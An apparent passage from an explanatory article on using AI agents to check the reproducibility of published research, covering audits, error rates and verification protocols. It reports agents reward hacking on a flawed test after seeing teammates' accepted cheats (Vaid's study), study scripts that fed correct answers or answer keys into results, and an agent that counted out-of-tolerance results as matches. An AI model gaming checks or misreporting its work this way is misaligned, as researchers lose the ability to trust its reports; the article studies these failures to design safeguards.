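Most of the checkers above only read, but a large experiment with AI agents gives some evidence on whether running the code helps. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, dated 19 November 2026 by Torres in *No. 036*, 2026) describes 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories run by people. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's work.

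Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that some agents reviewed studies by recalculating headline findings from saved output files, and every finding they tested reproduced. But other agents found serious faults in studies from the same experiment. In one study, the script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The saved output would contain those correct answers, so recalculating the result from it would confirm the result.

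The agents also founded a journal, whose referees normally read only the text of a paper. These referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions stated the limitation. According to the agent that edited the journal, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author or editor could therefore learn little from their objections.

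Reading the code worked better. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One problem was the script that replaced failed attempts. In another submission, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the third, the instructions gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that the test answers had leaked to the model. Without the leak, the model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

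Running code helped show which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A reader with only the referees' text would have overestimated the threat to the main conclusion from about half of the major criticisms and underestimated it from a fifth of the minor ones.

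The editor found three of the clearest faults by reading, so the examples don't fully support Maier's conclusion that agents find mistakes reliably only when they run the code. The experiment also didn't give the same papers to one group that could run code and another that could only read it. The reviewers did different jobs. Many also ran on the same few families of models, so they may have missed the same mistakes.

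There is similar evidence from ordinary software. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its AI code reviewer had better recall and precision when it could search the whole codebase and run the code. The reviewer looks for software bugs, not faults in statistical methods, but many of the errors in Moretti's code were ordinary bugs.

Running the code helps find these errors only if the agent does more than compare the final number with the paper's. In Moretti's case, an agent could print the instrument for one city over several years and see changes far larger than any real city would have. It could count how often the row above belongs to the previous year, or run the cleaning code twice and compare the two datasets. It could also change the 0.00001 to 1 and see the sign of the estimate reverse. Each of these tests takes a few lines of code, but the agent first has to suspect a problem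 in that step.

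## How much a reported discrepancy is worth

When an agent reports a discrepancy, it has found two numbers that differ, but the cause may be unknown. Suppose the school breakfast paper gives 3.2 and the agent gets 2.9. The authors may have made a mistake, but the difference could also come from the package, the software, chance or the agent. How much the report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely each explanation is and how many numbers the agent compared before it found one that differed.

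### Five explanations for one difference

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper has an error | Look for the number in the authors' saved output, and recalculate it from other figures in the paper | The saved output also gives 2.9, or the paper's own figures conflict |
| The package contains the wrong version of a file | Compare sample sizes and other results, and try earlier versions of the package | The sample sizes differ too, and another version gives 3.2 |
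| The software has changed | Run the same files in the software versions the authors used | The old versions give 3.2 |
| The result varies by chance | Run the code with several different random seeds | The results vary, and their range includes 3.2 |
| The check has an error | Start again from a clean copy of the package, and trace 2.9 to the line of code that produced it | The number changes, or it belongs to another regression |

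Some of these tests can mislead. If the script sets a random seed, the checker has to change it to see how much the result varies. The checker should also change only one thing at a time, because someone who installs older software and switches to another data file in the same run won't know which change reproduced the 3.2.

The authors' saved output is useful because it predates anything the agent did. If it shows the agent's 2.9, the agent probably ran the code correctly and the mistake is in the paper. If it shows the published 3.2, the authors did once get that number, so the discrepancy is more likely to come from a changed file, newer software or a mistake by the agent.

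Sometimes the paper alone is enough to judge a discrepancy. Suppose its table gives an estimate of 3.2, a standard error of 1.5 and a t-statistic of 1.93. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, but 3.2 divided by 1.5 is 2.13. An estimate of 2.9 would give 1.93, so the 3.2 is probably a misprint.

If a second person gets the same number as the agent, that rules out only some explanations for the discrepancy. Straus got the same sample size as Claude in the voting-by-mail study, which made a mistake by Claude unlikely, but the fault could still be in the paper, the package or the software.

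A discrepancy in a reanalysis may also come from a faulty description of the code in the paper, which was the most common cause that Kohler and colleagues found.

### How often a flag is right

Testing every explanation takes time, so it helps to know how often a checker's flags are right. That rate depends on the checker and on how many results really fail to reproduce. The figures in this example are illustrative.

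Suppose an agent checks 1,000 published results, of which 150 do not reproduce from their packages. It catches 90% of those 150 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 850:

- Correct flags: 150 × 0.90 = 135
- False alarms: 850 × 0.10 = 85

The agent flags 220 results, and 135 of those flags (61%) are right. It passes the other 780 results, including 15 that don't reproduce, so about 2% of its passes are wrong. Its passes are more reliable than its flags mainly because most of the results do reproduce.

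A false-alarm rate of 10% is plausible. When Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code on 54 social science packages, it got 6.6% of answers wrong, and nearly all of those errors were on results that people had already reproduced.

The next table shows what happens when the other figures change. The agent catches 90% of the real discrepancies in every row.

| Results that don't reproduce | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Passes that are wrong |
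|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 10% | 135 | 85 | 61% | 1.9% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 2% | 135 | 17 | 89% | 1.8% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 10% | 360 | 60 | 86% | 6.9% |

A flag is therefore less likely to be correct when the paper comes from a journal that tests every replication package before publication than when it comes from one that tests none, even if the same agent raised both flags. Lowering the agent's false-alarm rate makes its flags much more trustworthy but hardly changes how often a pass is wrong.

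Doing the same calculation with odds makes it easy to add a second check. Before any check, the odds that a result fails to reproduce are 150 to 850. The agent flags 90% of results that fail and 10% of those that don't, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 1,350 to 850, a probability of 61%. If a second agent with the same error rates also flags the result, the odds rise by another factor of nine and the probability reaches 93%. If the second agent passes it, the odds return to the original 150 to 850.

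This works only if the two agents make their mistakes independently. Running the same model twice may add very little. In the eye treatment study described earlier, six runs dropped the same 184 eyes because of the same coding mistake.

Published tests rarely supply all the figures that this calculation needs. For example, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured recall and precision on different models.

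A correct flag may also concern something minor, such as a rounding error. If one in five of the 135 real discrepancies changed a paper's conclusion, that would be 27 of the 220 flags, or about 12%.

### Counting articles instead of numbers

Large audits often report how many articles contain at least one discrepancy. By this measure, an article with more numbers is more likely to be flagged.

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct numbers and its errors are independent. The chance that it checks 30 correct numbers without a false alarm is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so it will flag about 45% of articles that contain 30 numbers and no discrepancy. With ten numbers per article it would flag 18%, and with 100 it would flag 87%.

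In practice, errors tend to cluster. An agent that opens the wrong data file may get a whole table wrong, which concentrates its false alarms in fewer articles. In the most extreme case, it would get all 30 numbers wrong in 2% of the articles and none wrong in the rest, so only 2% of faultless articles would be flagged. A reader who doesn't know how the errors cluster can't work out the false-alarm rate for articles from the rate for numbers.

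### 4,452 economics articles

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an audit of 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals, covering articles published since 2000. The workflow uses a language model to re-run the original calculations and compare the results with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

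The 78% includes any article with at least one difference, even if it is in a table in the online appendix, so it isn't the share of economics articles with wrong findings. The abstract and introduction don't give the minimum size of a difference, the number of flags that affect a main result, or the number that a person has confirmed, so the 78% can't show how many articles have a serious problem.

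A very low rate of discrepancies per number could produce a total this high. The 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues rebuilt had 14,214 table cells, an average of 296 each. If the economics articles had about as many cells each and one cell in 200 differed, independently of the others, 77% of the articles would have at least one discrepancy. Some of those discrepancies would be mistakes in the papers, and others could be errors in the workflow.

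The audit could therefore be consistent with the human finding that over 85% of claims in economics and political science reproduce. If each article made ten independent claims, and each claim had an 85% chance of reproducing, all ten would reproduce in only about 20% of articles (0.85¹⁰). The other 80% would contain at least one discrepancy.

The projects also examined different material. Many of the human teams worked at replication games, where they chose a paper from a shortlist of about five (Brodeur et al.) and then decided which claims to test. They probably gave most of their attention to the main results. Most of the journals they covered test packages before publication, whereas the five-journal collection goes back much further, to a time when such tests were less common.

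Schwartz and colleagues see reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a flag could also mean that the workflow misinterpreted it. They describe the project as ongoing, with less of the computing finished for appendices than for articles. They also improve the workflow as they learn from individual cases, so the count may change. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells models that can do this kind of work but does not endorse the results.

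The audit also tested how much estimates depend on small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This robustness check can't show that the published number is wrong. It also counts an article even if only one of its estimates changes that much, which happens easily when the estimate is small. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 is an increase of 200%, even if neither number is distinguishable from zero.

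Counting one main result per article would avoid much of this inflation. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study by Muravyev that does this for 1,328 finance articles, although it rebuilds the results from the underlying databases instead of using replication packages.

### The top papers at a machine learning conference

In July 2026, the company SAI published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. These were the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, SAI's tool downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the output with each claim.

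Only 104 of the papers had public code, but SAI completed checks of 105, and Huxiu does not explain the extra one. In 34 papers, more than 40% of the claims reproduced, and in eight papers more than 80% did. Another report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), says these figures refer to 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The choice of total makes little difference, since eight papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92.

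How the reports describe the other papers matters more. In 58 of the 92 papers, 40% of the claims or fewer reproduced. 程 writes that these 58 can no longer be reproduced, though some of them may have had several claims that did reproduce. The article does add that a failure to reproduce is very different from fraud.

SAI's scores also count experiments it never ran. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI left out experiments it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to 42% to 50%. Much of the apparent failure therefore reflects the limits of the audit.

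Those limits are understandable given the cost. SAI estimated the cost of fully re-running each of these papers at Google's public cloud prices. The median was about $8,900, but the estimate was over $100,000 each for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for one.

Even at the higher median, at least half of the tested claims in a typical paper did not reproduce. Some failed because the package lacked files or relied on broken software, and four papers needed models that are no longer online. For other claims, the code ran but gave a different result. This last group is the only one where the check produced a number that conflicts with the paper, and neither report includes a count of the claims in it.

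Two of SAI's examples show why the distinction matters. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In the version the authors released, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. The discrepancy is real, but the authors could have misreported the figure or uploaded the wrong version. Running the released model on the paper's tests would help show which happened. If it matched the published scores, the 0.77% would be hard to defend. If it didn't, the authors may have released a different model from the one they tested.

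The other paper included a table of scores from a judge model. The released code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. The table might be correct, but nobody could check it from those files.

SAI's business is reviewing research, so it has a commercial interest in finding a high failure rate. This makes outside confirmation more important, though it doesn't make the audit wrong. Neither report mentions people checking a sample of SAI's verdicts or quotes a reply from any author whose paper was criticised.

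### Audits that measured their own errors

Other audits show how researchers can test the quality of flags. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from another machine learning conference and could retrieve code for 87. Their agent compared each of these papers with its code, and the findings then went through a separate refutation step. This left 609 discrepancies, 388 of them of high or medium severity.

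Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings. They rated two (1.7%) as incorrect and twelve (10.0%) as either incorrect or trivial. This is good evidence that most of the discrepancies this system flags are real, but not that most of the papers' results are wrong, because the discrepancies were mainly missing code and differences between the method in the paper and in the code. Iversen and colleagues also found serious methodological problems and ordinary bugs, but less often.

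The share of papers reported to contain errors can depend heavily on how serious an error must be to count. 程 describes a checker based on GPT-5 that reads papers but does not run their code. It flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the papers it examined from leading AI conferences and journals. Errors that could affect how a reader interprets the results appeared in only 30.8% of papers from NeurIPS and 23.8% of papers from ICLR, two of the conferences.

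The checker's precision was 83.2%. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports the same percentage for what seems to be the same project, where experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings. It also warns that precision in a sample does not measure how common errors are across all 2,500 papers. To estimate how many papers have errors, researchers would also need to know how the false flags were spread among the papers and how many errors the checker missed.

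Repeating a check shows how much the verdict depends on the checker. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, helped organise a 19-day event in which people used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Abid says in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants wrote 6,816 reports on 2,226 papers.

An automatic judge decided that 23% of the papers had at least one falsified or contested claim. Here too, counting by paper makes the figure look large. Each paper had about 16 extracted claims. If each claim independently had only a 1.6% chance of that verdict, about 23% of the papers would still have at least one such claim. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, so at least a quarter had neither kind of result.

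Separate teams disagreed on whether claims in 242 papers reproduced. The papers alone can't explain these disagreements. The teams may have used different settings or run smaller versions of the experiment, or one of them may have made a mistake. Many AI papers also come without code, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents. An agent then has to write its own, so a failure could easily lie in the new code.

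### When the finding survives

Even when everyone agrees that a discrepancy is real, the paper's main claim may still hold. In September 2024 the journal *Science* published a study in which people talked to DebunkBot, an AI chatbot, about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by an average of 20% as a result. *Science* later published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates.

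Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand learned of problems in their study's public dataset that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. When they investigated, they found that the paper and the published code did not apply the screening criteria consistently. They reported this to the journal and sent it their raw data and updated results.

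Anyone who re-ran the published analysis could therefore have found a real discrepancy. But according to the notice, the new results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

The authors have a stake in that outcome, and *Science* was still evaluating the new results when it published the notice. Better evidence for the claim comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Because these are replications, mistakes in the original dataset can't explain their results, but they also can't show whether the numbers printed in the original paper are right.

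Whether a claim still holds also depends on its wording. If the breakfast estimate falls from 3.2 to 2.9 and its standard error is 1.5, the p-value rises from about 0.03 to just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The claim that breakfast has a "statistically significant" effect would then be false. But the evidence for an effect has barely changed, because the difference of 0.3 points is only a fifth of the standard error. Readers can see this if the report gives both estimates and their uncertainty. Reporting only that significance was lost makes the discrepancy sound much worse.

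### When the agent is right

An agent's answer can also be right when an expert's is wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The agents had to work out the answers themselves rather than re-run code, but it was still difficult to decide whose answer was wrong when an agent and an expert disagreed.

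GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, at first appeared to have several wrong answers. The researchers reviewed these with the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected the errors, these answers all turned out to be right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. If the researchers had assumed that the experts were right, they would have recorded each of these answers as a mistake by the agent.

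The corrections came from disagreements, so this kind of review can miss errors that an agent and an expert share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once in each setting, so another run could give a slightly different score.

The researchers also found disagreements that arose because two of the prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use. Correct calculations can give different numbers under different conventions, so the researchers changed the grading to allow the agents' choices. A checker could make the same kind of error by comparing a published percentage with one calculated from a different baseline.

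程 describes a case involving Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, whose AI model predicted boiling points that conflicted with a 75-year-old database. Pios first suspected the model, but traced the values back to the original literature and concluded that the database was wrong.

How much weight an agent's disagreement deserves depends on the agent, so these cases don mean that an expert should always defer. With web access, GLM 5.3, an openly available model, solved only 21 of the same 50 physics problems, even when graded against the corrected solutions. In the problem about black holes, it used formulas for five dimensions when the question called for four, an error that Chandra and colleagues say an expert might easily notice. A disagreement with GLM was therefore much more likely than one with Astra to mean that the agent was wrong, although both would have looked the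 same in a list of mismatched answers.

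## Procedures that make a check more reliable

A user can prevent many of these errors, or at least make them visible, by changing how the agent works. Most of these safeguards take little effort because an ordinary program can do the recording and comparing, but each catches only some of the errors.

### Running the untouched code first

Before editing anything, the assistant should run the code exactly as deposited and save the output or error message. If the original script prints 3.2 and the repaired version prints 2.9, the repair changed the result. If the original script crashes, the saved error message shows that the replication package didn't work as deposited, which an unreported fix would have hidden.

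Running the script takes seconds if it crashes at once, but a full run can take hours. It can't expose a mistake in the authors' code. A crash on the third line doesn't show whether the later lines work, so the agent should fix one fault at a time and rerun the code after each fix.

In *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*, Lakens (2026) warns that a stranger's code can delete files, read unrelated ones or send information over the internet, by accident or on purpose. He recommends running it in a container, a closed environment that keeps it away from the rest of the computer. The containers he describes have no internet connection while the code runs, so a script that downloads its own data will fail.

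### Logging every change

A diff is a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file. It marks deleted lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. Here is what one might look like for the breakfast script, written in R:

```
- scores <- read.csv("C:/Users/anna/scores.csv")
+ scores <- read.csv("data/scores.csv")
- mean(scores$maths)
+ mean(scores$maths, na.rm = TRUE)
```

The first change corrects a path. The second excludes pupils without a score from the average, which may be right, but a reader will want to know about it. An agent could describe both as "minor fixes to get the script running". Git, a common program for tracking versions of files, produces the diff automatically, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its report.

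A diff of the scripts doesn't show changes to software or data. Comparing lists of software versions from before and after the run shows whether a package was updated. Comparing hashes of the data files shows whether any were altered, because a hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents and changes if the contents change.

These records take almost no effort to make, but someone has to read them. If the agent has translated the whole script from Stata into Python, nearly every line will differ and the diff will be useless. Even a readable diff shows only what changed, so the reader still has to judge whether the change was correct.

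### Hiding the published results

An agent that hasn't seen the published result can't copy it from the paper or adjust the analysis until the output matches. Kohler and colleagues gave their agents empty tables and a description of the methods, but withheld the results. For a computational reproduction, the user can ask for, for example, "the breakfast coefficient in the second column of the main table", save the output with its hash, and only then compare it with the published number.

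An agent that hasn't been told the published number may still find it in the package, perhaps in a log file or in a comment such as "should be 3.2". The user therefore has to search the files for the number and turn off the agent's web access. Even then, the agent may remember the number from training.

Hiding the paper also removes information that helps an agent find the right file or regression. A good compromise is to provide the methods section and blank out the results. This compromise matters most when the agent has to write or rewrite code.

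### Comparing numbers with a program

A short script can compare the saved output with a list of the published numbers and apply the same rule to every pair. It can also count the pairs that nobody compared, so that a check of three cells isn't reported as "all results match". A script would also have prevented the wrong average in the voting-from-jail check and the claim that its numbers matched to four decimal places.

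Most of the work is preparing the list of published numbers that the script compares with the re-run results. If someone mistypes a number or links it to the wrong regression, the script will still make the comparison, so a person should check for these errors, at least in the main results.

The user should also choose the tolerance before seeing any output, because it can change the verdict. Suchow describes a large audit of social and behavioural science in which Miske and colleagues counted a claim as reproduced "precisely" if the numbers matched, and "approximately" if the effect size was within 15% of the original and the p-value within 0.05. They found that 53.6% of claims met the first standard and 73.5% met the second. If the original estimate is 3.2, a re-run estimate of 2.9 is about 9% lower, so it would fail the first standard but could pass the second.

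### Metacheck: a checker with fixed rules

Metacheck is a free tool that screens research papers for common problems. Its reproducibility module, which Lakens presented in October 2026, runs a paper's code and compares the results with the text using fixed rules and no language model. (Some of the modules it builds on can optionally use one, for example to work out which files belong to which study.)

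The module looks for files the code loads but the authors didn't share, paths that work only on the author's computer, packages the script never loads, and reported values the code never calculates. Lakens demonstrates it on two versions of a small classroom experiment. In the good version, the analysis code inserts every number into the text. In the bad version, Lakens typed the results by hand, left a value in the shared data that the reported analysis had excluded, reported some results the code doesn't compute, and made the script crash before the last analysis.

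A tool like this applies the same rules to every paper, and it won't rewrite an analysis to make the result match the published 3.2. But Lakens wrote both demonstration papers, so they show the kinds of fault the module is meant to find, not how often it finds them in other people's work. Scienceverse, the project behind Metacheck, warned users of an earlier version that false positives and negatives would occur "at unknown rates".

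Metacheck's server runs code in R and Python, according to its website, so it can't run the many economics packages written in Stata. By default, the module stops any script after ten minutes. DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Package 'metacheck'* that the tool identifies software packages by matching patterns in the code. It can miss a package name that the code builds as it runs, and it doesn't record which version the authors used, so it can't show that a software update caused a discrepancy.

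Metacheck's fixed rules can't establish whether the code is correct, so it would miss Moretti's unsorted instrument. It is therefore most useful as a first pass, before an agent or a person spends time on the package. It takes minutes on the shared server, and running it on the user's own computer requires several gigabytes of disk space.

### Gates that an agent has to pass

*Paper-replication* is a set of instructions and scripts meant to stop an agent from declaring success too soon. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) tested it on four papers about machine learning for physical systems. The agent could use each paper and its data but not the original code, so this was closer to a reanalysis than a replication.

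The agent first lists the paper's computational claims, such as an error rate or the shape of a curve, as "targets". For each target, it must save the output, a record of the run, the link between the code and the method in the paper, a comparison with the published result, and the place in the final report where the result appears. Scripts then check these records.

The workflow has a safeguard against each of three failures:

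- **Stopping early.** The scripts won't mark the job complete until every target has the status "matched", no target is still in progress and the final report exists.
- **Copying the paper.** The scripts take hashes of the paper's figures and source files and reject any output with the same hash. Saving a copied figure in another format would change its hash, so the agent also has to link each output to the run that produced it.
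- **Changing the criteria.** The agent has to write down what will count as a match before it judges the output.

Hans and Bilionis ran Codex with GPT-5.4 three times on each paper. All 12 runs passed, matching all 158 targets. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

The agent judged the 158 matches itself, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. It chose the targets, wrote the rule for each one and recorded the comparison. The scripts checked that the records existed and were consistent, but they could not detect a rule that was too lenient. The hashes that Hans and Bilionis describe protect the output, code and settings from later edits. They don't seem to protect the rule, so keeping it unchanged may depend on the agent following instructions.

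Hans and Bilionis also separately compared the results against thresholds they based on the accuracy reported in each paper. Of the 39 results they could score this way, 37 were within the threshold. The agent had counted the other two as matches, although one had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The agent's standard also varied from run to run. For one of the papers, the three runs used the same type of rule for only five of 11 claims.

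The gate against early completion could make lenient judgements more likely. An agent can record that a target failed, but the job then stays incomplete, and the agent received follow-up prompts to continue until every target matched. This is a bad incentive when the paper may be wrong. A better gate would accept "does not match" as a finished result if it came with the same evidence as a match.

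The study has no runs without the workflow, so there is no way to tell from it how much the gates helped. Its way of recording runs is still worth copying, because the records include failed and replaced attempts. A reader can see, for example, that one run took 71 recorded executions while two others on the same paper took 12 each.

### Why a second agent may add little

In the previous section's example, a second flag raises the probability of a real discrepancy from 61% to 93% if the two agents make their mistakes independently. If the second agent instead copies the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, it will agree with 95% of the first agent's correct flags but also with 55% of its false alarms. A second flag then raises the probability to only 73%.

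Two agents can make the same mistakes because they use the same model, because the same unclear README misleads both, or because one reads the other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the third cause in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test accepted only a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating.

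In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway, because the rejected code still showed them how to pass.

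A shared folder could have the same effect in a reproduction. If one agent writes there that "dropping the 2019 pupils gives 3.2", the next agent has a method and a sign that someone approved of it. Ten agents could then report the same match because of one bad decision.

Handing the work to a fresh agent seems to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In a reproduction, the hidden test could be a comparison with published numbers that none of the agents can see.

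These results may not apply to every model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and most experiments started with a cheat that Vaid had planted. The study shows how agents can come to share an error, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when they check papers.

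A useful repeat of the check starts from the original package in a new session, with no notes from the first run and preferably with a model from another company. This takes roughly twice as much computing. The repeat catches one-off mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but not errors that both models tend to make or that come from the package itself.

### Adding people to the check

A person is more likely than a second model to make different mistakes from the first, but costs more. Economics journals spend roughly $365 to $750 to check one article, according to estimates that Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. That paper, published in *PNAS*, reports a randomised trial of how well people check research with and without ChatGPT.

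At seven events between February and November 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results, so every team's task was possible.

Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance without reading the paper, data or code themselves, though nobody enforced this rule.

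| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time, if successful | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
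| Reported running two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

ChatGPT made no clear difference to whether people could reproduce a result, but teams that used it found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could, in theory, affect the claims) as teams without it. The size of this gap is uncertain because the number of major errors found varied a lot between teams, and human-only teams working in Stata did especially well. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

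None of the groups was good at finding the errors the organisers already knew about. The average team missed 85% of them, and the estimated gaps between groups imply that human-only teams missed nearly 80%. So a person who reads the code for a few hours and finds nothing has not shown that it is correct.

The models used are now very old. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists what was available at each event. The first two events had GPT-4, and GPT-4o was available from June. The last three also had o1-preview, an early reasoning model that couldn't open files. ChatGPT could run Python but not the Stata and R code in the packages, so people in the AI-led teams often had to run code on their own computers and report back.

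The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. In later tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran the packages itself and got every answer right for 78% of papers. Models also find many more errors than they did in 2024, at least when researchers have planted them.

But those tests don't show whether people find more errors with a current agent than without one. Nadgir and colleagues randomised people to work with or without an agent, but measured speed. A better agent might point people to errors they would have missed, or it might make them less likely to read the code. Until someone repeats the trial, a sensible precaution is for the person to read the most important code before seeing the agent's findings. This takes longer, but it keeps the agent's findings from influencing where the person looks.

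### Testing the checker with known errors

A user who plans to check many papers can measure the agent's error rates beforehand. The simplest way is to take packages that are known to reproduce and make several versions of each:

- In one, change the published number from 3.2 to 3.7 everywhere it appears in the paper. An agent that reports a match has made a false acceptance.
- In another, edit the script so that it drops the wrong pupils, and change the paper's numbers to fit. This tests whether the agent finds an error that a re-run would repeat.
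- In a third, delete the data behind one table. The agent should report that it can't check that table.
- Leave the last one alone. Any discrepancy the agent reports is a false alarm.

The altered number is especially useful, because the benchmarks described earlier reveal almost nothing about false acceptance.

A perfect score on a small test isn't very reassuring. If an agent catches all ten altered numbers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, the usual 95% upper confidence limit. If it catches 30 out of 30, that upper limit falls to about 10%. The CORE-Bench run cost about $2 per paper, so 30 checks would cost about $60, though preparing the files would take much longer.

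Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, so testing with them is likely to overstate how well the agent finds real errors. Real errors that aren't yet public make a better test, but few users have a collection of them. The *PNAS* trial used some that the Institute for Replication had found but not published.

### Asking the authors

The authors may be able to explain a discrepancy in one email. They might know that they uploaded an old file, or that the checker used the wrong table, as the agent apparently did with the voting-from-jail study.

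The Institute for Replication sends its reports to the original authors and publishes them, on average, about six months after the event. Contacting authors delays publication and takes up their time, so a checker should send only discrepancies that remain after a second run and a look at the code. The message should include the published and recomputed numbers, the exact command and the software versions.

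Some authors won't reply when asked about a difference, and those who do have an interest in the answer. If they attribute the difference to an old data file, the checker should ask for the right file and run it. Contacting authors doesn't help catch false matches, because checkers usually write to them only when the results differ.

### A short protocol

The first five steps may be enough for a quick check of one number. Anyone who plans to publish a discrepancy, or to rely on a match for an important decision, should do all nine.

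1. Write down which numbers to check, what difference will count as a match, and whether the check starts from raw data or the final dataset.
2. Keep an untouched copy of the package, record the hash of every file, and move the authors' saved results out of the working folder.
3. Run the original code in a container, with the authors' software versions if possible, and save the output or error.
4. Let the agent repair one fault at a time without seeing the published results, and save a diff after each repair.
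5. Save the final output, then compare it with the published numbers using a program.
6. Read the code behind the main result and count the rows after each merge or exclusion, even if the numbers match. Then ask an agent to look for errors too.
7. Repeat the check in a new session with a different model, starting from the untouched package.
8. For each remaining discrepancy, have a person trace the new number back to the line of code that produced it.
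9. Send the discrepancy and the evidence to the authors, and give them a reasonable time to reply.

Before checking a large batch of papers, the user should also test the agent on packages with known errors.

### What the report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to work out what the agent did without trusting its summary:

- the version of the package, and the data file from which the check started
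- the model, harness and full prompt, and whether the agent had the paper or access to the web
- what happened when the untouched code ran
- the complete diff, with any changes to software or data
- a table of every number checked, with the published value, the new value, the tolerance and the command that produced it
- a list of the results that were not checked, with reasons
- the number of runs and alternative analyses, including those that failed or disagreed
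- for each discrepancy, the most likely cause, the evidence for it, who confirmed it and what the authors replied
- a statement of which parts of the data and method nobody assessed

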